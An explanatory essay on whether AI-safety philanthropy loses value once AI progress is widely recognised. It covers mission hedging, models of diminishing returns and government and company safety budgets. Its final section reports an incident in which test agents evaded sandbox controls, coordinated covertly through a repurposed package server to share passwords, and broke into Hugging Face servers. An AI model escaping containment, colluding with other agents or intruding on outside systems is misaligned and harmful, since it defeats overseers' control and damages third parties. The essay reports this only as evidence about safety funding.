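# Does money for AI safety lose value once AI progress is obvious to everyone?

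## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

AI safety money pays for research, policy work, advocacy and outside scrutiny of AI companies, with the aim of lowering the risk of catastrophe from advanced AI. Some donors keep part of their wealth in AI-linked assets, such as shares in AI developers and chip makers, whose value rises with AI progress or with expectations of it. They plan to sell later and give more than they could today, especially if AI advances quickly and the danger grows with it. This is a form of mission hedging, which means investing so that one has more money in scenarios where one's cause needs it more. One objection is that many other people will also be giving in those scenarios.

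Suppose an engineer owns $1 million of shares in a chip maker and means to give all of it to AI safety. She could sell this year and pay several researchers. If she holds and AI progress stalls, the shares may lose half their value, but the danger is then further off and she can bear the loss. If progress speeds up, she may have $10 million when the danger is close. The case against waiting runs like this:

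1. AI-linked assets gain most at recognition, the period in which investors, governments and the public come to accept that AI is about to transform society.
2. Recognition brings other funders into AI safety.
3. The more money AI safety already has, the less good one more dollar does there.
4. So the engineer's shares gain most when a dollar for safety is least useful.

The marginal value of a dollar is the good it does when added to everything people already spend. It tends to fall as spending grows, because funders pick the most promising projects first. Premise 2 describes crowding in, where an event or other people's spending draws new funders into a field. Crowding out happens when one funder's spending replaces money that another would have given. The engineer could run into both. After a government starts funding the field, she might pay for a laboratory that a ministry would otherwise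 have funded, and her gift would then achieve only what the ministry does with the money it saves.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone, because a dollar may also do more good at recognition for reasons unrelated to other funders. For example, an advocacy group might win a law in a month of public alarm that it could not have won in the previous ten years. Line 4 is true only if the new funders lower the value of a dollar by more than the urgency raises it. Even if line 4 is true, it does not show that the engineer should sell today. If her shares rise tenfold while the value of a dollar falls by half, she does five times as much good by waiting. Premise 1 also raises a question of timing, since investors may catch on well before legislatures do, and she could sell and give in between.

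### Hedging and seeking profit

People hold AI shares to fund safety work because of two different beliefs, which are often confused. The hedging belief is that money for safety does more good if AI progresses quickly. A donor with this belief can think that the stock market prices AI companies correctly and expect no better return than an index fund would give. She buys the shares to have more money if AI progresses quickly, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance while expecting to lose a little on it. The profit belief is that the market underestimates AI, so the shares are cheap. Someone with this belief would want the same shares even if she were saving to buy malaria nets.

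A recent argument for waiting relies heavily on the profit belief. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast episode from summer 2026, the researchers Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss returns of 10 to 100 times for a philanthropist who takes transformative AI seriously, and why the market does not seem to price this in. They also say donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, a period in which AI speeds up AI research, rather than before it.

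The crowding objection weakens the hedging belief more. A pure hedger owns the shares only because a dollar is worth more in the fast world, and that stops being true if enough other money arrives there. For the profit seeker, the other money only reduces a gain that may be large enough to remain worthwhile. Premise 1 fits the profit seeker better. If her profit comes from other investors' mistake, she collects it when they correct the mistake, which amounts to recognition, at least among investors.

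### Roth Tran's proposal for endowments

Mission hedging began as an investment strategy for charitable endowments, unrelated to AI. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (2015), the economist Brigitte Roth Tran asked how a foundation should invest in a firm whose business conflicts with the foundation's mission. Campaigners were then pressing universities and foundations to sell their fossil fuel shares. Endowments usually either sold such holdings or ignored the conflict and sought the best financial return. Roth Tran proposed a third option, buying more. A foundation that fights lung cancer might own more tobacco stock than an ordinary investor would, because a rise in smoking increases both the tobacco companies' profits and the foundation's need for funds.

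Roth Tran's 2017 version, a Federal Reserve working paper, sets out the model step by step. A foundation wants to reduce some bad activity. It chooses its investments, and then a shock changes the level of the bad activity and the returns on the investments together. The foundation spends whatever it now has on reducing the activity. Roth Tran asks what happens to the expected good if the foundation moves a small slice of its portfolio from asset k to asset j. Per unit of portfolio weight, the change is

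a₀ × Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k) + a₀ × E[U_A] × E[r_j − r_k]

Here a₀ is the starting endowment, U_A is the good that one more dollar does after the shock, and r_j and r_k are the returns on the two assets. E is the average over all possible futures, and Cov, the covariance, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The right-hand term is the ordinary financial one, which favors j if its average return is higher than k's. The covariance term is the hedge, which is positive when j does better than k in the futures where a dollar does the most good. It can justify holding j even if j's average return is somewhat lower.

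For an objectionable firm, the covariance is positive only if a dollar does more good when there is more of the bad activity. Roth Tran gives two ways this can happen. Each additional unit of damage may do more harm than the one before, as with habitat loss, where losing the last patch matters far more than losing the first. Or the remedy may work in proportion to the problem, as when an advertising campaign that persuades a fixed fraction of smokers to quit helps more people when more people smoke.

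In the basic model, the outcome depends only on the level of the bad activity and the foundation's own money. Leaving out other funders' spending is a fair simplification for a foundation with a narrow mission and few rivals, but in AI safety that spending is the point in dispute. The covariance formula would still hold with other funders included. However, their money would enter into U_A, and if it rose fast enough with the price of AI shares, the covariance would turn negative.

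Roth Tran (2019) published the final version in the journal *American Economic Review: Insights*. "This is a specific strategy for specific foundations," she told the American Economic Association (2019), adding that she was not arguing against divestment in general. A university with a broad educational mission, for instance, has no particular reason to hedge against climate change with oil shares.

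### The extension to AI

On 18 February 2018, Hauke Hillebrandt extended the idea beyond foundations and applied it to AI in *A generalized strategy of 'mission hedging'*. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. He suggested that a donor worried about AI might invest in the technology companies that could speed up the dangerous technology and give the profits to organisations that guard against it. For this to work, he wrote, the market has to be efficient enough that the donor's purchase does not in effect finance the company, which is a fair assumption for shares in a large listed firm but a poor one for seed money in a start-up. The company should also preferably cause the problem rather than just prosper alongside it, because its share price then tracks the problem more closely.

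A reader asked why anyone should prefer this to earning as much as possible, since more money is surely better. Hillebrandt added a worked example about climate change that measures benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. The example starts with a $1 million endowment and two equally likely futures. In the mild one, the world warms by 1 degree and fossil fuel shares do badly. In the severe one, it warms by 4 degrees, fossil fuel shares do well, and climate work produces ten times as many QALYs per dollar.

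| Future | QALYs per $1,000 | Profit, fossil fuel shares | QALYs | Profit, ordinary portfolio | QALYs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 10 | $10,000 | 100 | $50,000 | 500 |
| 4 degrees | 100 | $60,000 | 6,000 | $50,000 | 5,000 |
| Average | | $35,000 | 3,050 | $50,000 | 2,750 |

The hedged endowment earns $15,000 less on average but produces 300 more QALYs, because it has its money in the severe future, where a dollar buys ten times as much. All the figures are invented, and the result depends on that tenfold difference. With these profits, hedging produces more QALYs only if a dollar buys more than four times as much in the severe future as in the mild one. If alarm over 4 degrees of warming brought in so many other funders that $1,000 bought only 30 QALYs in the severe future, the fossil fuel portfolio would average 950 QALYs and the ordinary one 1,000. Hedging would then be a mistake,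 even though a dollar would still do three times as much good in the severe future.

In 2021 Jonas Vollmer adapted the spreadsheet to AI in a comment under Hillebrandt's post. He assumed that if transformative AI came soon, AI companies would return 20% a year for ten years and a dollar would be ten times as useful as if it came late. To separate hedging from profit seeking, he kept the average return on AI shares no higher than the world market's, "otherwise we're just making a bet on AI". The benefit of hedging was equal to an extra 2% of return a year. Vollmer guessed that this was less than the extra profit available to someone who thinks the market is wrong about AI.

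Michael Dickens, who also built the fuller model in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, reran Vollmer's numbers to account for the volatility of AI shares. The benefit became a loss of 1.1% a year. When he assumed a dollar was 100 times as useful in the fast world, instead of 10 times, the loss became a gain equal to 24% a year. Dickens was only about 60% confident that he had set up the calculation correctly, but the swing shows that the result depends almost entirely on how much more useful a dollar is in the fast world, which nobody in the exchange had measured.

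### The objections of 2018

Hillebrandt saw part of this difficulty himself, and wrote in the essay that the value of a donation might follow an upside-down U as share prices rise. Climate work would at first become more valuable as fossil fuel shares rose, then lose value as they rose further, because it would be too late to do much. He was not describing competition from other donors, but in both cases the hedger makes her largest gains in the futures where her donations help least.

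A commenter asked whether other donors might give more to some problems as they get worse. Dramatic climate damage, for example, could attract more funding early enough to help. The commenter did not conclude that such problems are unimportant, since two equally bad developments might attract very different amounts of money. The better investment would then be one that gains value when the problem worsens and funding doesn't follow. This improves on the original idea but is hard to apply to AI. Share prices rise when investors notice something, and other people can usually see it too. AI shares come closest to being that kind of investment if they rise because of profits that alarm nobody.

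Kit Harris, whom Hillebrandt had thanked for discussing the draft, replied on the day the essay appeared. Harris wrote that it is often unclear whether an asset will rise or fall when donations become more cost-effective. A donor who is confident that the asset will rise should buy more of it than an ordinary investor would, and one who is confident that it will fall should hold less. If it could go either way, the approach is weaker. Harris noted that most discussion assumed the "evil" asset moves in the same direction as the value of a donation, although finding any asset with a reliable relation in either direction might be most of the challenge. By Harris's rule, the engineer should own fewer AI shares than an ordinary investor would if crowding is strong enough that safety money is worth least when AI shares are high.

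A few days later a user called kbog accepted that donations probably go further when problems get worse, but thought the effect was very small. Hillebrandt answered that it could be substantial where one piece of work benefits everyone affected, because the value of that work grows with the number of people affected. Another reader went further than kbog, arguing that the growth of a harmful industry makes the problem bigger but may do more to make it less neglected or harder to make headway on. This claim combines premises 2 and 3. The same reader pointed out that a scandal might both foreshadow the dangers of advanced AI and lower the developers' share prices, which would leave the hedger poorer at the moment of alarm. Hillebrandt expected little of this, because deaths involving self-driving cars had not shaken investors' confidence in the technology.

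### The argument in 2026

These were side remarks in 2018, when hardly any donor had an AI fortune to give away. By 2025 such fortunes were large enough to make the question practical. The head of Manifund, a platform that mostly funds AI safety projects, gave a talk called *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025). He put yearly spending at hundreds of billions of dollars on AI and hundreds of millions on safety, and expected safety's share to grow "as people wake up". He added that even if the share stayed constant, safety money would grow as fast as spending on AI.

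The following August, Carol N (2026) turned this into a reply to MacAskill in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, published by Manifund. Carol N imagines a donor who can either give $1 billion this year, making up half of all philanthropic funding, or wait for the money to grow tenfold. But future donors already own AI shares. Carol N estimates that about $100 billion a year from them is waiting to become available, and that it will also grow tenfold. The patient donor's $10 billion would then be about 1% of a total of $1 trillion a year.

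The tenfold gain does not cause the donor's share to fall from a half to a hundredth, since it multiplies everybody's money alike. The share falls once other people can sell wealth that they cannot sell yet, mostly stock in Anthropic, OpenAI and similar companies. This version of the argument therefore doesn't require governments or the public to be won over, because the new donors were convinced years ago and have been waiting for cash. It does depend on what Carol N calls a simple model, in which a donor's impact is proportional to her share of total funding. Taken literally, the model implies that philanthropy as a whole achieves no more with a trillion dollars a year than with two billion.

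## How is the value of one more safety dollar worked out?

The simple model in Carol N's reply for Manifund assumes that extra money loses value at a particular rate. If the true rate is slower, the same influx of funding weakens the case for waiting much less.

Call the total that people spend on AI safety F, and suppose that one more dollar does this much good:

k × F^(−η)

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent η (the Greek letter eta) sets how quickly money loses value. When F rises by 1%, the next dollar does about η% less good. Larger increases have these effects:

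| η | Value of the next dollar after funding doubles | After funding grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 71% of before | 32% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 1% |

When η is 1, the next dollar is worth k / F. The total good done by all the dollars then grows with the logarithm of F, so this case is called logarithmic returns. Each doubling of funding does the same amount of good, so going from $100 million to $200 million achieves as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion but costs a tenth as much.

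For a small donor, Carol N's model gives the same result, because the donor's share of all funding is the gift divided by F. With the logarithm, however, philanthropy as a whole achieves more as it grows.

### Why returns might be logarithmic

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford, gave two reasons to expect roughly logarithmic returns from research in a series of essays in 2014 and 2015. He began with a single problem of unknown difficulty. Spending on it achieves nothing until the total reaches some threshold, and then the problem is solved. Nobody knows the threshold, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough description of that ignorance, he treats every doubling within a plausible range as equally likely to contain it. If the range runs from x to y, then

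chance of success by the time spending reaches z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose, as an illustration, that a problem in AI safety could cost anything from $10 million to $10 billion. The range covers three tenfold steps, so each step has a one in three chance of containing the answer. The cheapest step costs $90 million and the dearest $9 billion. Seen from the start, an extra $1 million adds about 0.14 percentage points to the chance of success when spending stands at $100 million, and a tenth of that when it stands at $1 billion. This is η = 1.

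A donor who arrives late can see whether the problem is still open. If it is, the next million dollars adds about 0.22 percentage points to the chance of success after $100 million has been spent, and 0.04 points after $1 billion. This is a fivefold fall instead of a tenfold one. The tenfold fall also includes the even chance that someone solved the problem in between, in which case her money would add nothing. Cotton-Barratt also tried a distribution with no upper limit on the difficulty. Under that distribution, the chance of success from the next dollar is inversely proportional to the money already spent, even when the donor knows that all of it failed.

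Cotton-Barratt's other reason applies to a whole field. He imagines many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with no strong link between how hard a problem is and how much good solving it does. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each. Solving each group does about the same amount of good, but the groups cost $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. People who start with the easiest problems therefore pay ten times as much for each group as for the one before.

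Cotton-Barratt finds roughly logarithmic returns whether researchers always pick the problem with the best remaining value for money or know nothing about the problems and work on all of them at once. The value of money falls somewhat more slowly in the second case. His spreadsheet has 100 equally useful problems, each 5% harder than the one before. When the resources spent rose from 200 units to 1,000, the value of the next unit fell to about a quarter, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it fell by a factor of only 1.4 instead of 2. These declines correspond to exponents (η) of about 0.86 and 0.5.

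The slower fall happens because the field runs out of problems and researchers crowd onto the few that remain. Cotton-Barratt doubts that this happens much in practice, because work in a field usually raises more questions than it answers. With 200 problems in the spreadsheet, the same doubling cut the value by a factor of 1.9, close to the logarithmic result.

The field model also works only if no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. That is doubtful for AI safety, where one reliable method for making powerful AI systems do what people intend might be worth more than all other discoveries combined. In that case, Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the model of a single problem of unknown difficulty, where returns are logarithmic on average but don't follow a smooth curve in any actual history.

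*Part 4* (2015) of the series takes its evidence from drug approvals, experience curves (the fall in a product's cost as firms make more of it), quality of life and the history of research. J. W. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that a dollar of drug research, adjusted for inflation, contributed about 100 times as much to new drugs in 1950 as in 2010. Logarithmic returns would produce this kind of decline, because an industry that raised its spending by a constant percentage every year would keep finding about the same number of drugs, at a rising cost per drug. But stricter regulation could also raise that cost, so the drug record is consistent with η = 1 without establishing it. The decline also stopped around 2010, partly because companies turned to rare diseases.

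None of this is a measurement of AI safety. A commenter on Kwa (2022), *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, calls the logarithmic model "essentially an ignorance prior", meaning a starting assumption for when nothing is known about a problem's structure. The commenter thinks far fewer problems turn out, in hindsight, to have followed it.

Kwa gives an example where it clearly fails. If you pay people to haul away a huge pile of trash from a backyard, the last load costs about as much as the first, so η is near 0, at least until the trucks get in each other's way. Some safety work may be similar. Running the same tests on every new AI model is a repeated task with a fairly predictable price, while working out what to test for is a one-off problem of the kind Cotton-Barratt had in mind. A single η for all of AI safety is an average over both kinds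 of work.

### Spending now or holding

The engineer with $1 million of chip shares can use the formula to compare selling today with waiting. A dollar that she gives today does k × F^(−η) of good. Suppose she holds it instead and it grows to R dollars, while total safety funding grows to c times its present size. Each of her later dollars then does u × k × (cF)^(−η). The need factor u stands for everything except other people's money that makes a dollar more or less useful later, such as the urgency of the problem or the time left to finish the work. Dividing the good she does later by the good she could do now cancels k and F, which leaves

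R × u / c^η

Holding is better if this exceeds 1. Suppose her shares quadruple while safety funding grows tenfold, and u is 1, meaning a later dollar would be just as useful as a present one if funding had stayed the same.

| η | Good done by a dollar held, relative to one spent now | u needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 25 |

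With logarithmic returns she should sell now, because she would do less than half as much good by waiting, but with η = 0.5 she should wait. The two choices are equally good at an η of about 0.6, which is well within the range the spreadsheet models produced. So even a donor who knew exactly how much money was coming could make the wrong decision by misjudging η.

The gap is wider in Manifund's example, where the donor's money grows tenfold and total funding grows 500-fold. With η = 1, a dollar held does a fiftieth as much good as one spent now. With η = 0.5, it does 0.45 times as much, so spending now is still better, though a moderately urgent future could reverse that. Without that urgency, holding is better only if η is below about 0.37.

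That donor's gift is also too large for the formula, which applies only to gifts that are small compared with F. If a billion dollars doubles the field's funding, each dollar she spends does less good than the one before. When the logarithm is applied to her whole gift, the early billion adds 0.69 units of good and the late ten billion adds 0.01, a ratio of about 69 to 1 instead of 50 to 1.

R and c both depend on when she sells and gives. Suppose investors catch on before other funders do, so that at some point her shares have tripled while safety funding has only doubled. With η = 1 and u = 1, a dollar held until then does 1.5 times as much good as one spent today. If she waits until her shares have quadrupled, and funding has grown tenfold by then, the dollar does only 0.4 times as much good as one spent today.

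### One year's money or the running total

F could mean yearly spending or total spending to date, and the choice makes a large difference to c. Suppose a field has spent $200 million a year for ten years, or $2 billion in all, and then starts spending $2 billion a year. Yearly spending has grown tenfold, but after a year at the new rate, total spending has only doubled.

Cotton-Barratt's reasons for logarithmic returns apply to cumulative funding. A problem solved in 2020 is still solved in 2030, and the next one costs more because the easier work has already been done. Manifund's comparison instead uses shares of a single year's funding. Using yearly funding requires a different reason for diminishing returns, and the obvious one is that only so many capable people and sensible projects are available at one time.

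Suppose the outcome depends only on the total spent on safety by the time very powerful AI arrives, no matter who spent it or when. A dollar given today and a dollar given in five years then each add one dollar to that total, and newcomers' money lowers the value of both equally. Crowding in is therefore hardly a reason against waiting, and the engineer should hold her shares as long as they grow, whether the newcomers bring a billion dollars or a trillion.

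The commenter on Kwa makes a related point about Covid vaccines. When the disease appeared, nobody had spent anything on a vaccine, so the first few million dollars would have looked very valuable under the logarithmic model. But far more money was obviously coming, whatever the early donors did. In such a case, early money is valuable if it pays for something that the later billions cannot, or if it causes the later spending.

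The ratio R × u / c^η therefore fits best where each period has its own stock of work that can't be done later, such as trying to influence a vote in a legislature, and worst for a research question that a later funder could pay someone to answer.

### Fast and slow progress

The engineer does not know what R will be, and R and c are likely to be high together, so she has to calculate the value of her money in each future and then average the results. She can use the same method to compare AI shares with other investments, which is the comparison mission hedging is concerned with.

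Suppose fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. The numbers here are again illustrative. AI shares return 3.5 times the money invested if progress is fast and 0.5 times if it is slow, while a broad index fund returns 2 times in both cases. The shares also return 2 times on average, so expected profit gives no reason to choose them over the fund. If a dollar does 1 unit of good in the slow world, it does u / c^η units in the fast world, where u and c now compare the fast world with the slow one instead of the future with the present.

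Suppose that a dollar is twice as useful in the fast world (u = 2) and that no extra funders arrive there (c = 1). A dollar invested in AI shares does on average

½ × 3.5 × 2 + ½ × 0.5 × 1 = 3.75

units of good, and a dollar in the index does

½ × 2 × 2 + ½ × 2 × 1 = 3

Now suppose funding in the fast world is ten times what it is in the slow one, with η = 1. A dollar in the fast world then achieves only 2 / 10 = 0.2 units. The shares bring in as much money as before, but most of it arrives in that world, where it achieves little, so the ranking reverses.

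| Funding in the fast world, relative to the slow one | Good per dollar in the fast world | AI shares | Index fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same (c = 1) | 2 | 3.75 | 3 |
| Double (c = 2) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tenfold (c = 10) | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The tie at c = 2 follows from how the shares differ from the index. They pay 1.5 more in the fast world and 1.5 less in the slow one. Buying them moves money from one future to the other without adding any on average, and the move helps only if a dollar does more good where it arrives than where it came from. That means u / c^η must exceed 1, or

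u > c^η

Different odds would not change the rule as long as the shares' average return still equals the index's. Bigger or smaller swings in the share price would not change it either. They only affect how much the donor gains or loses by hedging. In Roth Tran's terms, the rule is the condition for a positive covariance between the shares' return and the value of a dollar.

The result also depends on the exponent η. If η is 0.5, the tie comes when funding in the fast world is four times as large, rather than twice as large as with logarithmic returns. If crowding in makes funding ten times as large, u must exceed 3.2 for the hedge to help, compared with 10 under logarithmic returns.

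When the average returns differ, the condition changes. Let AI shares return a in the fast world and b in the slow one, and let the index return r in both. With even odds, the shares are better if

u / c^η > (r − b) / (a − r)

In the illustration, the right-hand side is 1.5 / 1.5 = 1. It was 4 in Hillebrandt's climate example because his fossil fuel shares earned less on average than the ordinary portfolio. The threshold is lower for a donor who thinks AI shares are underpriced. If the engineer thinks her shares are equally likely to rise tenfold or lose half their value, the right-hand side is 1.5 / 8, or about 0.19. Even with tenfold crowding in and η = 1, a fast-world dollar still does 0.2 units of good, so her shares do slightly more good than the index, 1.25 units to 1.2. That advantage would come only from the shares' higher expected return, since the hedging part of her reasoning has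 failed completely.

An investment that beats the index may still do less good than spending the money now. If the slow world leaves funding and need as they are today, a dollar spent now does 1 unit of good. Under tenfold crowding in, a dollar invested in the illustration's AI shares does 0.6 units and a dollar in the index fund does 1.2, so only the index fund is better than spending now.

Even without newcomers, c could be high because existing donors hold AI investments, so hedging works best for a donor when the others have not hedged. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen of Manifund suspects that much of the wealth of two of the largest safety funders, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, depends on AI, as does that of AI company employees. If every safety funder held only the AI shares of the illustration, funding would be 3.5 / 0.5 = 7 times larger in the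 fast world. If they held half in AI shares and half in the index, it would be 2.2 times larger, which makes the hedge a slight mistake when u = 2 and η = 1.

A commenter on Chen's questions suggested that heavy exposure to AI might be acceptable, because safety funding could be worth much less if AI companies crash. In the formula, this is a claim that u is large. That may be true, but the argument works only if u exceeds c^η, and the donors' exposure has also raised c.

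### What the formula leaves out

The formula adds all safety dollars into a single total, as if any of them could pay for any piece of work. In practice, an AI company will not pay outsiders to campaign against its own plans, and a government grant may come with a ban on lobbying. Suppose that donors independent of the companies spend $1 billion, and that companies then add $9 billion. If the companies' money can pay for all the same work, the independent donors face a crowding factor, c, of 10. If only a tenth of it can, they face a factor of 1.9. With u = 2 and η = 1, hedging is clearly a mistake at a factor of 10 and just worthwhile at 1.9, though total spending is $10 billion in both cases. A donor who funds work that new funders avoid should therefore calculate c from the money available for that work, not from the field's total.

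Assuming that the value of an extra dollar declines smoothly from the first dollar onward is another simplification, because some projects achieve nothing until they reach a minimum size. In the Covid example, going from $1 million to $2 million would not have noticeably improved anyone's chance of getting a vaccine to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have. Cotton-Barratt makes the general point that if a task includes a large, predictable piece of work as well as an uncertain one, it can't succeed until someone has paid for the predictable piece. Below that point, other people's money makes an extra dollar more valuable. For example, if an engineer can afford only a fifth of a national campaign, their money is worth more when four other people each pay for a fifth too.

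A similar problem can arise in very small fields, which may have no organisations to fund. Another commenter on Kwa's post looked into adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors and could not find any organisations working on it. Building organisations first might fix this, but it takes time, and the first dollars would then do less good than the formula implies. Cotton-Barratt also expects the logarithmic approximation to break down near the beginning and the end of a field.

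The formula also counts wasted dollars the same as well-spent ones. If newcomers mostly pay for work that nobody needs, the good opportunities remain open and F overstates crowding. Newcomers can also make things worse. Forethought's list of objections to saving includes the risk that overspending attracts grifters or distorts the field. A rush of careless spending could fill the field with people who follow the grants and bid up salaries, so that a careful donor pays more for the same work.

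Some spending may do direct harm, such as a safety project that makes dangerous systems more capable or a badly drafted law that blocks a better one. A commenter on Kwa cites Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker in AI governance, as saying that almost all the interventions he examines in that area are as likely to do harm as good. If newcomers fund such projects without examining them, their money may add little useful work, and some of it may cause new damage. A dollar for repairing that damage could then be worth more than before the newcomers came, even though their arrival left the world worse off.

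## Do governments and AI companies spend more on safety once the danger is visible?

Two recent events made AI suddenly look more powerful or more dangerous to people outside the field. OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and in July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Within months of each event, governments and companies put more effort into safety, as premise 2 of the crowding argument implies. But the political interest that followed ChatGPT faded in about two years, and the British government's response to the break-in, the easiest to quantify, fell far short of a tenfold increase.

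### The institutes that followed ChatGPT

Within four months of ChatGPT's release, 58% of American adults had heard of it. Governments then began setting up bodies to test advanced AI models and study their risks, as *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes. In early 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, which became the UK AI Safety Institute. The United States launched its own institute that November. Japan, Canada and South Korea announced plans for similar bodies, and in autumn 2024 the US government announced an international network that also included Australia, France and the European Union.

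ChatGPT's release also convinced many people that AI was important, and many of them concluded that they should build more of it. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI in the months after the release, about 80 times the British sum. Mistral, a new French developer, raised €105 million from investors, nearly as much as the British government had promised its taskforce.

By 2025 this second reaction was winning. International summits in Britain in 2023 and Seoul in 2024 had focused on safety, but the 2025 summit in Paris ended with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI investments. The US vice president, JD Vance, criticised "hand-wringing about safety" there, and the American and British governments refused to sign the closing statement. Britain then renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and dropped its promise to study bias. The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and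 Innovation, with a new task of resisting foreign regulation of American technology. That year's statement on AI by the leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, did not contain the word "safety".

Kraus attributes much of the change to the Trump administration, but France had changed its position earlier. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing rules for general-purpose AI in the EU's AI Act, although it had proposed such rules 18 months before. Mistral had raised its money in between, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, was warning that heavy compliance costs could kill the company. This is a problem for premise 2, because a government that realizes how much AI matters may decide to protect its own AI industry and spend nothing more on safety.

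Budgets changed less than speeches did. The British department for science and technology planned to give the AI Security Institute £66 million in the 2025/26 financial year and £60 million (about $80 million) in each of the next four years, "to maintain current operations" (DSIT 2025). That is a 9% cut followed by a freeze. If prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will buy about 6% less than the first. The same plan more than doubles the yearly budget of ARIA, an agency for speculative research, from £184 million to £400 million.

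The UK government confirmed the institute's four-year total of £240 million. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the money comes from the £2 billion for the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan, so the institute receives about an eighth of the funding for a programme that mainly promotes AI. The institute gives some of its money to outside researchers. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* describes a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project.

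The institute therefore survived the change of mood, but its budget stopped growing while AI companies kept spending more. A donor who expected in 2023 that government safety money would keep pace with AI would have overestimated the crowding factor.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks. In each task, an AI agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains how agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. They turned a server that supplied software packages into a message board, where they shared passwords and ways of breaking into systems. Almost all the tasks they discussed there were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never answered correctly before July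 2026.

Agents that were stuck began to look for solutions on other companies' systems. From 10 July they used passwords found on the internet and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on dozens of Hugging Face servers, and they obtained some private data. Hugging Face reported the intrusion publicly on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, and two days later the company disclosed that its models were responsible. It called the incident a "warning shot".

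OpenAI first tightened the controls on its infrastructure, "at the cost of research velocity". OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes larger changes. The company stopped reinforcement learning (a form of training by trial and error) for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold and moved staff to security, safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). It began requiring automated monitoring whenever it trains or tests its stronger models with tools.

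This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers, not 20% of OpenAI's whole budget. If the company monitored $1 billion of computing in a year, the monitoring would cost an extra $200 million, or two and a half times the British institute's planned yearly budget. OpenAI has not published the actual total or the number of staff it moved. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

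The break-in was only one reason for these changes. On 7 August, after an unreleased model called Astra produced strong test results, OpenAI could not rule out that it had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the new measures as part of a broader tightening as models become more capable, not simply a reaction to the break-in. If that is true, some of the extra effort would have come even without a public incident.

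It is also unclear how widely AI companies learned this lesson. Axios reports that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Yet Constantin writes that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after the worrying test results. It kept its new safeguards after the pause ended. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, still describes isolated environments for research and close monitoring of models that staff use internally.

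On the day of the Astra launch, OpenAI also committed $1 billion to cyberdefence. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) reports that American operators of essential services will get priority. The News International's *OpenAI pledges $1 billion for cyberdefense as AI safety scrutiny mounts* (2026) describes the commitment as subsidised access to OpenAI's own security tools. This access may protect hospitals and power stations, but research groups can't use it to pay salaries. Counting it as $1 billion in cash for AI safety funding would greatly exaggerate how much competition a donor to outside research now faces.

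*Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 27 July that Hugging Face had also asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power and full records of what the agents had done, and that OpenAI had agreed to neither request.

### What AI companies spend on safety

No leading AI developer publishes its yearly safety spending. Outsiders can count safety staff, but this leaves out computing costs, or they can count research papers, but this leaves out unpublished work. Four months before the break-in, Olson (2026) relied on a rough staffing estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Olson wrote that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, and that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" beside the money for more powerful systems.

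The companies spend so much in total that even a small share of it matters. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than $100 million a day, which exceeds the British institute's planned budget for a whole year. If Anthropic devoted 1% of this spending to safety, that would be about $400 million a year, comparable to Manifund's 2025 estimate for the entire field, and 5% would be $2 billion. Without knowing the percentage, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they spend less on safety than all other funders combined or several times more.

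According to the same source, Anthropic's computing costs are growing fourfold each year. If safety spending stayed at a constant share of those costs, it would quadruple too, even if nothing alarming happened. So if a company reports a big increase in its safety budget after an incident, part of that increase may come from the company's growth.

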